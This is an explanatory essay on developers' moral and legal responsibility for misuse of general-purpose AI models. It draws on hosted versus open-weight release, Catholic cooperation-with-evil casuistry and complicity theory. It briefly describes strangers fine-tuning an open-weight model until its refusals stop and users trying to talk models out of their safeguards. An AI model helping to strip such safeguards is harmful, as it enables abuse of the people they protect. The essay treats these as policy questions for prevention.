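# How far AI developers share blame for the misuse of general-purpose models

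## What developers release, and what it means to share blame

Misuse of an AI model means a person's deliberate use of it to wrong somebody else, as when a swindler has a chatbot write letters to the people he means to rob. In a malfunction, by contrast, the model does damage that no user intended. The swindler is the principal wrongdoer, since the fraud is his own act. The company that trained the model, any other company that ran it, and whoever decided to let strangers use it are contributors, people or companies whose acts help a wrong along without being the wrong itself. Lawyers and moral philosophers were arguing about contributors, such as a dealer who sells a gun to a stranger, long before there were computers. AI makes the old question harder in at least one respect, because a general-purpose model can help with almost anything.

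### General-purpose models and the chain behind them

Most earlier AI systems did one job. A bank that wanted to predict which borrowers would default, for example, trained a system on past loans with known outcomes. The developer, who often worked alongside the bank, could see fairly well what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with general-purpose models, which developers train without any particular job in mind. A language model is first trained to fill in missing words in huge amounts of text. To do that well it has to learn how words go together, and what it learns is also useful for tasks nobody chose in advance, from drafting a contract to finding a bug in a program. The European Union's AI Act accordingly defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its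 competence at many distinct tasks.

A developer cannot simply leave out the harmful uses, because they often draw on much the same skills as the good ones. Writing a letter that persuades a pensioner to call her real bank takes much the same skill as writing one that persuades her to call a fake one. Some abilities are easier to separate from the rest, and a developer can filter especially dangerous material out of the training text, but persuasive writing is harder to separate.

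Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. The report distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. The difference matters for misuse because some safeguards are in the weights and others are only in the surrounding software, so someone who obtains the weights alone can run the model without the software safeguards.

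Several other businesses may come between the developer and the user. A host runs the model on its machines. An adapter trains it further on narrower material, which is called fine-tuning. An integrator builds it into a product, and a deployer offers the product to customers. A shop's customer-service chatbot may well run on a model from a company the shopper has never heard of. One firm can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it offers its own model through ChatGPT.

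Wang and colleagues point out that this arrangement puts the developer far from any eventual harm. Many uses are hard or impossible to foresee, and courts seldom hold people liable for what they could not foresee. Nobody sues telephone makers over crimes planned by phone. But Wang and colleagues refuse to exempt the companies at the top of the chain, because those companies are few, many others depend on them, and they can still control what they release. The telephone comparison also seems somewhat doubtful, because a telephone company only carries a swindler's call, while a general-purpose model can write what he says.

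Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty because, as Wang and colleagues observe, once an adapter has retrained a model, nobody can cleanly divide the result into the developer's part and the adapter's part. After a car crash, by contrast, an engineer can often take out the brakes and examine them separately. The AI Act deals with this difficulty partly by making a business that substantially modifies a system its legal provider, with a provider's duties.

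### Hosted access and open weights

A developer can let people use a model while its weights stay on the provider's computers. Users either type into an app or have their own software send requests through a programming interface (API). Both are hosted access in the broad sense, though Bengio and colleagues use the term only for apps. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that a provider in this position can watch for suspicious patterns of use and for attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards, ask for proof of a user's age or profession, and close accounts. Even when a customer fine-tunes a model through the API, the provider keeps control of the altered copy.

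None of these measures works perfectly. Ramakrishnan reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it examined. A provider may also see many requests and still know little about their purpose, particularly when people use the model through another company's product.

With open weights, by contrast, the developer posts the weights on the internet, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, though people often call such models "open source". Nobody can recall the copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person needs only one copy that somebody kept. A corrected version reaches only those who choose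 to install it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer also cannot watch for abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source after publishing a model's weights. Nor can it keep the safeguards in place. If it has trained the model to refuse certain requests, someone else can train the model on examples of complying with them until the refusals stop. That person can then share the altered copy with many people who lack the skill to remove the safeguards themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as an international concern because copies cross borders and cannot be recalled.

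How much skill the alteration takes depends on the model. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models requires a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits the danger from those models mostly to well-equipped wrongdoers. A small model that runs on a home computer has no such barrier. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can defend against malicious fine-tuning by removing harmful examples from the training data. This can be ten times as effective as defences added later, although the model may lose some useful abilities.

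The developer of an open-weight model makes nearly all of its choices before publication, while a provider of hosted access keeps making choices for as long as an account stays open. If blame depends on what people could have known and done, the open-weight developer will usually have to answer for its forecast of how the model would be used, and the hosted provider for its day-to-day conduct.

Users' independence from the developer makes misuse of open weights hard to stop, but it is also what users want from them, so publishing weights is not necessarily less responsible than withholding them. That independence lets a hospital keep patient records on its own premises and lets speakers of a neglected language adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. It also lets outside researchers look inside a model and check what its developer says about it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge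 that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

Developers also have options in between. In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups or releases progressively more capable versions, and can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing the smallest version in February and holding back larger ones for fear of misuse. A developer can also give different people different levels of access. Ramakrishnan mentions that in 2026 Anthropic gave one powerful model first to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI offered vetted access for high-risk cybersecurity work. Staging gives the developer time to find flaws, but if the last stage is open publication, the developer still loses control of the model at that point.

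### Four questions about responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for a harm may want to know who caused it, who deserves blame, who must pay for it, or who should prevent the next one. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar fourfold distinction from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability, and the responsibility that comes with a role. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, counts six concepts and suggests that confusion among them causes many disputes about responsibility.

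Suppose an office cleaner breaks the rules by propping open a side door while she carries out the rubbish, and a burglar walks in and takes a designer's laptop. Both of them caused the loss, because the burglar would have gone elsewhere if the door had been shut. The burglar deserves most of the blame, and the cleaner deserves a little for her carelessness. The burglar owes the price of the laptop but has vanished, and a court might well order the cleaning company to pay for its employee's lapse even if no manager did anything wrong. The building's owner, who has done nothing wrong so far, is probably the person best placed to prevent the next burglary, by fitting a door that closes by itself.

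If the owner then does nothing and thieves come in by the same door twice more, he starts to deserve blame as well. Neglecting a duty to prevent future harm gives other people a reason to blame you later.

Causation is usually the easiest of these matters to establish, but it settles the least about blame. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which an act is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. If someone props a door open and a burglar steals an unattended laptop, the open door, the burglar's visit and the unattended laptop are together enough for the theft. Without the open door, the other two are not enough, so propping it open is a cause. The architect's decision to put a door there is also a cause by the same reasoning. This test makes nearly everyone in a supply chain, including the electricity company,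 a cause of whatever a customer does with the product. Porter and colleagues therefore treat causation as necessary for blame and legal liability, but not sufficient for either.

Blame requires something more, and the main dispute is over what that is. Knowledge, control and intention all matter. Because intention matters, Catholic moralists distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, from material cooperation, in which the helper contributes to the wrong without intending it.

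The duty to prevent misuse also has limits. Porter and colleagues argue that a responsibility attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the means the person has, and free of conflict with that person's other duties. Switching off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded is not achievable, so it makes no sense to give a developer that task. It may be very reasonable, though, to require the developer to test the model before release.

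### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming a developer for a harm does not always reduce the user's blame, though people often talk as if there were a fixed amount to divide between them. Suppose two arsonists, unknown to each other, set fire to opposite ends of the same barn, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Each man did everything he would have done alone, with the same intention and the same result. It would be very odd if the first man's guilt fell by half when the police discovered the second.

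Responsibility is less clear when each person supplies only part of what the wrong needs. If a safe takes two thieves to lift, each contributes less than one very strong thief would have, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes each of them less responsible. If it does, each thief is less responsible because he contributed less, not because his partner is also guilty. He would be just as much to blame if his partner were an innocent removal man who had come to the wrong address.

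A developer can therefore be to blame for misuse even when the user acted maliciously, and blaming the developer need not excuse the user. Whether the developer is to blame, and how much compared with the user, depends on what the developer did, what it knew, and what it could have done instead.

People may treat blame as a fixed sum because compensation works that way: it should not exceed the victim's loss. Under joint and several liability, the rule that *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* examines, each defendant is liable for the entire harm, but the victim cannot recover more than that in total, so whatever one defendant pays reduces what the others owe the victim. If the other defendants have no money, a court can make a solvent company pay for everything without finding that it deserves all the blame.

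### Three test cases

According to Bengio and colleagues, scams and non-consensual sexual images are well-documented misuses of AI, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. The cases below are invented, and differ mainly in who holds the weights and how much of the model's use its developer can see.

In Case A, a fraudster opens an account with a hosted chatbot and asks for polite, fluent letters from a bank to its customers. He never mentions fraud, and his requests look just like those of real bank employees. Several pensioners lose their savings.

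In Case B, a developer publishes the weights of an image model that it trained to refuse requests for sexual pictures of real people. Strangers retrain a copy until it stops refusing, then share it, and others use it to make such pictures of colleagues and former partners. The developer cannot see who is doing this or recall the copies.

In Case C, a business buys API access to a hosted model. The provider's monitoring system repeatedly flags the account for what looks like hacking into other companies' computers. The provider could investigate or close the account, but it keeps serving the customer.

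## How moral theologians reasoned from cases about helping a wrongdoer

Catholic priests have long had to judge people who helped with a wrong, because people confess to helping as well as to wrongs they committed themselves. For example, a maid may have let her employer's lover into the house, or a clerk may have copied out a statement that will harm somebody. The priest has to tell them whether they sinned and whether they may keep doing the job. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* (Rubio, 2017) describes the textbooks that prepared priests for such questions. Catholics call these textbooks manuals and their authors manualists. The manuals dominated seminaries in the United States for much of the twentieth century.

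The manualists reasoned largely by casuistry, which starts from cases where the verdict is clear and works towards unclear ones by comparing their similarities and differences. Most people would excuse a bank manager who hands over cash at gunpoint, but nobody would excuse one who did it for a share of the money. If racketeers blackmail the manager into embezzling for them, he is also under pressure, but he has time to think and has to deceive his employer. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation*, a short guide to the subject, counts the blackmailed manager as a real partner in the crime but treats the robbed manager's case as open to argument.

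### The servant and the ladder

The best-known starting point for reasoning about help with wrongdoing is a case about a servant. In March 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five moral opinions as "scandalous and in practice pernicious", in the English version reproduced in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*. Proposition 51 concerns a servant who knowingly lets his master climb on his shoulders to get through a window and violate a young woman, and who often helps him by carrying a ladder or opening a door. According to the condemned opinion, the servant does not commit a mortal sin, meaning one grave enough to cut him off from God, if he acts from fear of considerable harm, such as his master mistreating him, giving him savage looks or throwing him out of the house.

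The condemnation implies that a helper can sin gravely without wanting the wrong to happen. As the Jesuit philosopher Kevin Flannery points out in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (2021), the servant need not want the young woman violated. The condemnation also implies that fear for one's job does not excuse every kind of help.

The reason the excuse fails is less clear. The harms ranged from savage looks to dismissal, which could ruin a servant. Perhaps the pope meant that all these harms were too small to justify helping with so grave a crime, in which case a servant who helped with a knife at his throat might still be innocent. Or perhaps he meant that nobody may give this sort of help for any reason. The text fits either reading, and the two lead to very different rules.

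### Liguori's definition

Catholic theologians still use Alphonsus Liguori's wording of the distinction between formal and material cooperation. Liguori (1696–1787), who founded the Redemptorist order, spent much of his life preaching and hearing confessions in rural southern Italy. He expanded an older Jesuit manual so heavily that readers came to regard it as his own work.

Liguori wrote that cooperation is formal if it "concurs in the bad will of the other", and material if it contributes only to the other's bad action, which the helper does not intend. Formal cooperation is always a sin. Material cooperation is permissible if the helper's act is good or morally neutral in itself and he has a just reason for it, proportionate to the gravity of the other person's sin and the closeness of the help. Later theologians call such a reason a proportionate reason.

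In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, the American moral theologian Germain Grisez illustrates the definition with two police officers ordered to keep anti-abortion campaigners from talking to women outside a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants it to make money. Jane opposes abortion and obeys only because she fears losing her job. Grisez, who considers abortion a grave wrong, concludes that George cooperates formally and Jane only materially, though a passer-by would see no difference between them.

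Someone who dislikes a wrong may still cooperate in it formally. In another of Grisez's examples, Christine manages an agency for temporary workers, and a large client wants the agency to supply "hostesses" who will provide sex. She finds this repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply the women and only passes along the bills and payments. Grisez says she still cooperates formally in prostitution, because she intends the escort service to do its part so that she can get the rest of the client's business. Thomistica similarly argues that people can intend what they do not want, since they can be forced into formal cooperation.

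Material cooperation is so common that nobody could avoid all of it. Grisez notes that grocers materially cooperate with gluttony, and postmen with the use of pornography. Taxpayers help to fund policies they may rightly think wicked, yet he believes they have a duty to pay.

### Letters, gifts and a lookout

Liguori's verdicts are stricter than his definition might suggest. He held, against other theologians, that a servant may never write or carry love letters to his master's mistress, even in grave fear, because the servant cooperates formally by fostering his master's "obscene love". Several earlier writers had allowed a servant to take food or other small presents to a prostitute, but Liguori thought that even this was intrinsically evil, because the presents sustain the affair. In a book for confessors, he wrote that a man who keeps watch so that an assassin can rob or kill more safely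 sins mortally, and that not even the threat of death excuses him.

In all these cases, the help seems to encourage the wrongdoer as well as assist him. A love letter keeps the affair going, and a lookout makes the killer bolder. Holding a ladder, by contrast, only gets a man up to a window. Liguori wrote that holding a ladder for a thief, or opening a strong-box for him, is "truly indifferent", because a person might do either for a good or bad purpose.

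That is hard to reconcile with Proposition 51, in which a ladder is part of a mortal sin, or with the verdict on presents. As Flannery observes, one could just as well call delivering a gift indifferent. A basket of fruit is surely at least as innocent in itself as a ladder set against a stranger's window. Flannery suspects that Liguori eventually noticed the difficulty, because later editions of his manual contain an essay agreeing with Thomas Aquinas that no voluntary human act is morally indifferent. But Liguori, who was running a religious order and about to become a bishop, never revised the passages that depended on indifferent acts.

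Liguori ruled that a servant could not carry letters to an employer's lover, even out of grave fear. Later manualists did not always follow him. Rubio reports that Heribert Jone, whose manual appeared in English in 1945, thought employees might sometimes have to carry such letters, or even drive customers to a brothel.

### Closeness, necessity and bad example

Liguori had said that closer help needs a stronger reason, but not how to measure closeness. The manualists therefore graded cooperation by proximity, meaning how near the help is to the wrong in the chain of causes. Immediate cooperation is taking part in the wrongful act itself, as bank clerks do when robbers force them to open the vault and bag the money. Mediate cooperation is help by a separate act, and it can be proximate or remote. An encyclopedia article, *Sin, Cooperation in*, gives the example of a sinful operation, where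 the anaesthetist's help is proximate and that of a nurse who prepares the instruments beforehand is remote.

The surgeon needs instruments as much as an anaesthetic, so even remote help may be indispensable. The manualists also found no precise line between proximate and remote help. According to Grisez, they disagreed even about immediate cooperation. Some held that it is always formal. Many others thought it could be material, but some of them considered it always wrong, while others made an exception when only something like property was at stake, as it is for the bank clerks. The Catholic bishops of the United States tried to settle the question in 1994. In a text that Health Progress quotes, they wrote that immediate material cooperation is wrong except in some cases of duress, and that without duress it is equivalent to "implicit formal cooperation". Grisez objects that this is contradictory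 because it makes the same help both material and formal.

Necessity, unlike proximity, concerns whether the wrong would have failed or been harder without the help. Thomas Slater, an English-language manualist whom Rubio discusses, considered a shop clerk who sells things that customers may misuse. He thought the sale was excusable if refusing it would cause the clerk a serious enough loss, especially if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. This is an early and rather cautious form of the replaceability argument, the claim that a supplier adds nothing to a wrong if someone else would have supplied the same thing. For Slater, availability elsewhere strengthens an existing excuse but is not an excuse by itself. His general rule was that the clerk needs a stronger reason to sell when the sin is graver, or when the help is closer to the sin or more necessary to it.

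Manualists also asked whether the helper knew of the wrong or only suspected it, how often he had to help, and whether his livelihood depended on it. They usually expected him to have a grave reason for helping if the wrong would hurt a third party. In the 1950s, Gerald Kelly applied similar questions to a nurse whose hospital asks her to assist at operations the Church forbids. He concluded that she may sometimes do so, depending on how often it happens, how hard it would be to find another post, and whether a protest would achieve anything. He added that the good a Catholic nurse can do in such a hospital outweighs occasional help of this kind.

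Scandal, in the theologians' sense, means leading someone else into sin. A householder who leaves money out to test whether a servant will steal it risks giving scandal, because he tempts her to do something she was not already planning. A cooperator, by contrast, helps with a wrong that the other person has already decided to commit. The same act can be both scandal and cooperation. Grisez imagines junior doctors who would lose their careers if they refused to assist at procedures they think immoral. Their reason for assisting might be strong enough to justify the cooperation, but colleagues who have little to lose by refusing may follow their example, and that alone could oblige the junior doctors to refuse.

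### The link to double effect

Material cooperation is a special case of a wider problem in Catholic ethics, that of deciding when a person may do something good that also has a bad effect. The usual answer is the principle of double effect. For example, a doctor might foresee that the morphine needed to stop a dying patient's pain will also shorten her life. He may give it if the act is good or morally neutral in itself, if he intends only to relieve the pain, if the harm is not the means of relieving it, and if he has a proportionate reason for accepting the harm.

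A material cooperator is in much the same position, except that the bad effect he foresees is another person's wrongdoing. The morphine acts on the patient's body whatever anyone decides, whereas the thief still has to choose to climb the ladder. The helper may therefore be less sure of what will happen and may find it easier to deny responsibility. Liguori's formula still requires him to have a reason proportionate to the theft.

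Thomistica explains that the principle of double effect applies only to acts that are not already wrong. Formal cooperation is already wrong, so the principle cannot justify it, whatever the helper's reasons. A strong enough reason can justify material cooperation, so much depends on how one classifies the help.

### How strong a reason must be

Grisez accepts Liguori's definition and three conditions but finds four faults in how Liguori states the third. Liguori compared the helper's reason for acting with the gravity of the sin and the closeness of the help. Grisez thinks a reason can only be compared with other reasons, so the helper should weigh it against his reasons for refusing. Liguori also overlooked most of the harm that helping can do, because the wrong itself is seldom the only bad result and sometimes not the worst. He said too little about what makes the reasons for refusing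 stronger or weaker, such as the size and likelihood of the harm and how sure the helper is of his own judgement. Finally, he did not explain how to tell whether a reason is proportionate.

To correct the second of these faults, Grisez gives a long list of side effects, many of which build up gradually. Pedro, who buys vegetables for a grocery chain, deals with growers who mistreat their migrant workers. He does not intend the mistreatment, but it comes to bother him less because he has to accept it to do his job. Helen, a secretary, types letters that sometimes contain lies. She wants to get ahead, so she suggests a better phrase here and there, and once she does this to make a lie more convincing, she is cooperating formally. She may then discover that the firm belongs to a criminal syndicate, but by then she has had several pay rises and finds it hard to leave.

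Some other harms arise because people notice who is helping. A respectable helper reassures the wrongdoer and makes the wrong look less bad to everyone else. The victims may regard the helper as one of the people who hurt them, and he loses his standing to object. If Pedro campaigned against the growers while still buying from them, nobody would take him seriously. Grisez also thinks material cooperation tends to prolong a bad situation. A wife who makes excuses for her husband's drinking may help the family get by for now, but she makes it easier for him to keep drinking.

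How much these harms count depends on the helper's situation. A man of sixty who cannot otherwise support his family has a stronger reason to stay with a subtly fraudulent employer than a computer programmer who could easily find honest work. The helper also has a stronger reason to refuse if refusing would probably prevent the wrong or make it much less harmful. Liguori mentioned this possibility only briefly, but many manualists called such help "necessary" cooperation.

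Grisez departs most from the manualists by giving proximity no weight of its own. He grants that close help is often worse than distant help, because it is more likely to corrupt the helper, encourage the wrongdoer and set a bad example, but he thinks closeness doesn't matter when it doesn't make these effects more likely. His most striking example is Jesus carrying his own cross to Calvary. Jesus took part directly in a grave injustice against himself, and no Christian would say that he did wrong. The example is persuasive against anyone who thinks closeness is always decisive, but less so against someone who treats it as one consideration among several, because Jesus was also the victim, unlike the anaesthetist.

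Grisez says that no one can judge whether a reason is strong enough by adding up benefits and harms, because they have no common unit. He recommends that the helper first look for another way to achieve his good purpose, and then examine his motives. For example, a woman might realise that she really stays in a compromising job for the company of two friends, whom she could easily keep seeing after she left. If the helper is still unsure, he should apply the Golden Rule separately to each person his help would affect. If even this fails, he may choose what his "better, Christian self feels comfortable with".

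This advice is sensible for an honest person making up her own mind. It is less useful for judging someone else, or when there is reason to suspect that the person's conscience is easily satisfied. Grisez would probably not count this as an objection, since he says at the outset that he is writing from the point of view of the person acting, and that an outside observer's point of view may suit the law.

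### Whether a formal cooperator must share the intention

The Latin of Liguori's definition of formal cooperation, *concurrit ad malam voluntatem*, can be translated in two ways. Grisez takes it to mean that the helper's will agrees with the wrongdoer's, so that cooperation is formal only if they share at least one bad intention. If a gang boss burns down a warehouse for revenge, and an informer helps her because he enjoys watching fires, his cooperation is formal on this reading because they both intend the fire. Flannery takes Liguori to mean that the helper contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will, which he can do without sharing any of the wrongdoer's intentions.

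Flannery's main example is a medical student who opposes abortion but hands the instruments to a doctor performing one, because otherwise he would fail his internship. The order of the instruments on the tray and the way the patient is lying make sense only as parts of what the doctor is trying to do. By handing over the instruments, the student enters what Flannery calls this "scene" and so cooperates formally. A receptionist who keeps people out of the room during every kind of operation, and has never given much thought to abortion, cooperates only materially, because his job makes sense whatever the operation. A receptionist who did the same work but supported the abortion would cooperate formally. Flannery therefore agrees with Grisez that sharing the intention is enough to make help formal, but denies that it is necessary.

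Flannery's reading fits Liguori's verdict on the love letters well. The frightened servant who carries them does not share his master's passion, yet Liguori calls his cooperation formal. The reading also fits Proposition 51, though Innocent XI did not use the word "formal". But Liguori also says that another person's wickedness cannot make your indifferent act intrinsically evil. This suggests that entering someone else's scene should not be enough to make cooperation formal, and Flannery admits that the passage is a problem. Grisez, arguing against the American bishops, warns that if help could be formal without any shared bad intention, a secretary who types her employer's lies would be guilty of lying along with him, and Jesus would have formally cooperated in his own execution. Flannery does not discuss the crucifixion example, which seems awkward for his account too.

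It is also not always clear where one act ends and the next begins. Flannery (2013), in *Two Factors in the Analysis of Cooperation in Evil*, calls the units that separate material from formal help "segments of intelligibility". But how intelligible an act is by itself depends on how one describes it. Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Avoiding Cooperation with Evil* discusses whether a Catholic taxi driver may accept a passenger who wants to go to a strip club. If the driver's act is described as driving a passenger across town, it makes sense whatever the passenger does on arrival, but if it is described as taking a man to a strip club, it is harder to understand apart from what he does there.

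Flannery and others also object that if intention is decisive, a helper might escape blame just by thinking the right thoughts. Flannery (2017), in *Cooperation in Evil and Thomas Aquinas's Understanding of Justice*, agrees with the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that the manuals suffer from "Cartesian psychology", in which an intention is a private event inside the mind. In an example from Thomistica, a gangster asks a shopkeeper in a mafia-controlled district for free goods, and the shopkeeper hands them over while telling himself that it is a promotional offer. He is still paying extortion. The manualist Hieronymus Noldin had argued that if an act, by its nature or circumstances, serves only the wrong, then whoever does it implicitly intends the wrong, even if he says otherwise.

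Grisez thinks people are aware of what they intend, even when they describe it dishonestly, so he rejects the idea of an implicit intention. But he does not think a helper can simply choose a convenient intention. Although Christine hated prostitution and told herself that she was keeping her distance from it, Grisez found that she intended the escort service to supply the women.

The two accounts may therefore be closer in practice than in theory. Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil*, counts help as formal if the helper intends any wrongful choice by the other person, including a wrongful step in preparation for a later wrong. The servant in Proposition 51 does not intend the master to violate the young woman, but he does intend him to climb through the window, since that is how he hopes to keep his job. Climbing through it in order to violate her is already wrong,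 so by Watt's standard the servant cooperates formally, which is the result Flannery wants. But the argument over how strictly to read Liguori has continued. Charles Capps proposed a stricter interpretation in 2015, and Adam Bailey answered him in *Shared Intention and Cooperation with Evil* (2018).

### The victim, and wrongs with many contributors

Flannery also objects that theologians since Proposition 51 have concentrated on the helper and the wrongdoer and have never mentioned the person who gets hurt. This objection applies however one defines formal cooperation. In the proposition itself, the young woman appears only as the reason for the climb. Flannery prefers Aquinas, who wrote no treatise on cooperation and discussed helpers mainly when asking who must make amends for a theft. Aquinas held that anyone who caused the theft may owe restitution, even if he gained nothing from it,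 and that someone who orders a wrong is guiltier than the person who carries it out. This approach starts with the injured person's loss and works back to everyone responsible.

The manualists did usually ask for a graver reason if the wrong would harm a third party, so "never" is too strong. Rubio notes that Bernard Häring, whose experience of the Second World War convinced him that moral theology must prepare people to resist evil, went further. He allowed material cooperation that unjustly harms someone else only if it prevents greater harm to others or to the helper. But Flannery is right about Liguori's formula, which measures the gravity of the sin. As Grisez points out, the gravity of an injustice and the number of its victims usually vary independently. Defrauding a thousand pensioners, for example, may be the same kind of sin as defrauding one.

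The manuals also contain little about wrongs to which thousands of people contribute. Most of their cases involve a servant, clerk or nurse who has little power and deals with one identifiable wrongdoer. Rubio cites Jone's view that a person must make real sacrifices for someone he meets who is in extreme need, but not for a whole country in extreme need, because the country would still be in need even if he gave away everything he owned. By similar reasoning, one customer's purchase from a clothing factory that exploits its workers is remote and makes almost no difference. But every customer could reason this way, and the factory would continue to exploit its workers.

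Rubio wants to extend the old scheme to such cases by drawing on womanist theologians, who begin from Black women's experience of racism and sexism. Writers such as Shawn Copeland and Jamie Phelps hold that comfortable Christians share responsibility for unjust institutions even when they cannot change them alone. Rubio thinks people should resist the harm they are connected to, in whatever ways their circumstances allow. She does not conclude that everyone must withdraw from every tainted institution, which would be impossible. On this view Kelly's nurse may perhaps keep her job, but reflecting on the good she does there is not enough.

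Some theologians would abandon the language of cooperation. Alex Mikulich, Laurie Cassidy and Margaret Pfeil argue that it suggests an innocent person facing an evil outside her, whereas people live inside unjust systems and benefit from them. Rubio replies that the manualists' penitents were hardly innocent either, and that a general confession of complicity can let people overlook the particular links they could do something about. Dominic Farrell reports a different criticism from the ethicist Albino Barrera, who considers the traditional criteria inadequate for market harms made up of many small contributions and draws on the secular philosopher Christopher Kutz. Rubio's proposal does not really answer Barrera, because it gives the customer a reason to do something about the factory but no way to tell how much of the harm she is responsible for or when she has done enough.

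### What comparing cases can settle

Comparing two cases that differ in only one respect can show that the difference matters morally. George and Jane do the same work outside the same clinic, so if George is more to blame, his intention must be the reason. The verdicts in such cases can also be more secure than the theories behind them. In *Cooperation with evil* (2019), Flannery accepts most of Liguori's judgements but argues that their philosophical basis is often incoherent.

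Comparing two cases seldom shows how much a consideration matters, and a helper needs to know this when considerations conflict. The manualists were fairly open about the difficulty. Henry Davis, an English Jesuit, wrote that there was "no more difficult question in the whole range of Moral Theology", and he expected theologians to disagree about all but the most obvious cases. Rubio remarks that the manualists did not usually say what counted as a grave reason.

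Moral theologians disagree even when they apply the same criteria to the same facts. In 2014 the owners of Hobby Lobby, an American company, objected before the Supreme Court to providing employees with health insurance that covered certain contraceptives. Sixty-seven Catholic scholars supported the owners, arguing that the company would be making a substantial, direct and necessary contribution to a grave sin without a proportionate reason. Rubio, who also works from the manuals, judges the connection remote and unnecessary. They disagree about how closely an employer is connected to an employee's private decision, and the old cases about servants and ladders don't settle that question.

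Help is harder to judge before it has been given. A confessor hears about something that has already happened and can ask what the penitent knew, whom it hurt and what else she could have done. Health Care Ethics USA contrasts this with a Catholic hospital deciding whether to merge with one that performs operations the Church forbids. The hospital has to judge its own part in acts that nobody has yet committed, and the journal calls such judgements "much more opaque".

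## What philosophers say makes a contributor complicit

The manualists could list the factors that make help worse, but they had no settled way of combining them. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin propose one in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The book opens with a conversation Lepora had, which the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* retells. After a health talk in a poor country at war, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in the rapes.

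### Four factors

Lepora and Goodin hold that a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how far she is responsible for her own act, how much that act contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, puts this in symbols:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper is responsible only if she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that the other person was doing wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, she is not to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, for example, is complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy. Knowledge includes what the helper "could and should have known", so deliberately not asking does not excuse a supplier.

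How bad a wrong is differs from how much the wrongdoer is to blame for it. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress and Sam doesn't. It seems to follow that someone who knowingly helps a madman commit a murder can't be excused by the madman's insanity.

Because the formula adds shared purpose at the end, a helper who does not share the purpose can still deserve considerable blame. Lepora and Goodin think sharing the purpose increases blame by degrees, whereas Liguori drew a sharp line based on the helper's will.

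Nobody has a unit for badness, so the formula cannot really produce a number. Taken literally, it also never multiplies shared purpose by badness, so hoping that a shoplifter succeeds would, oddly, add as much blame as hoping that a murderer does. The formula works better as a "decision heuristic", which is how the book's abstract presents it. It is most useful for showing which excuses remove all blame (as for a bank teller at gunpoint) and which only reduce it.

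Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and they think that knowingly contributing to a wrong from outside in this way is enough. But a complicit helper only has "a case to answer", and she may have a very good answer. On this view, a hardware shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives, knowing that one of them will probably be used to stab someone, might also have a case to answer. It can answer that people need knives to cut bread. If so, calling the developer of a general-purpose model complicit in some fraud is not yet much of a criticism.

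### How much the help contributes

A lookout and a getaway driver in a bank robbery are co-principals, not just contributors, because what they do is part of the robbery. A neighbour who knows about the robbery and says nothing contributes only if his silence makes a difference, for example by encouraging the gang to try again.

For contributors proper, Lepora and Goodin begin with how essential the help is. Help is definitely essential if every way of carrying out the wrong requires it, and potentially essential if only some ways do. They define the help's "centrality" as the share of ways that require it, weighted by how likely each way is. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a burglar will climb through a window, and otherwise he will pick the lock. If he can only reach the window with his cousin's ladder, the cousin's help has a centrality of 0.6. If there is an even chance that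 he could have found another ladder, the centrality falls to 0.3.

Proximity concerns how many accidents and free choices still lie between the help and the wrong. The manualists also graded help by proximity, but Lepora and Goodin explain more clearly why it matters: each further step makes it less certain that the wrong will happen. This reasoning gives more of an excuse to someone who helps one stranger than to someone who supplies a million. If one buyer in a hundred thousand is a swindler, any single sale is almost certainly harmless. After a million sales, the seller should expect about ten swindlers, and the chance that there are none is less than one in twenty thousand. The seller can therefore be practically certain that some frauds will occur, even though each one is still remote from the seller.

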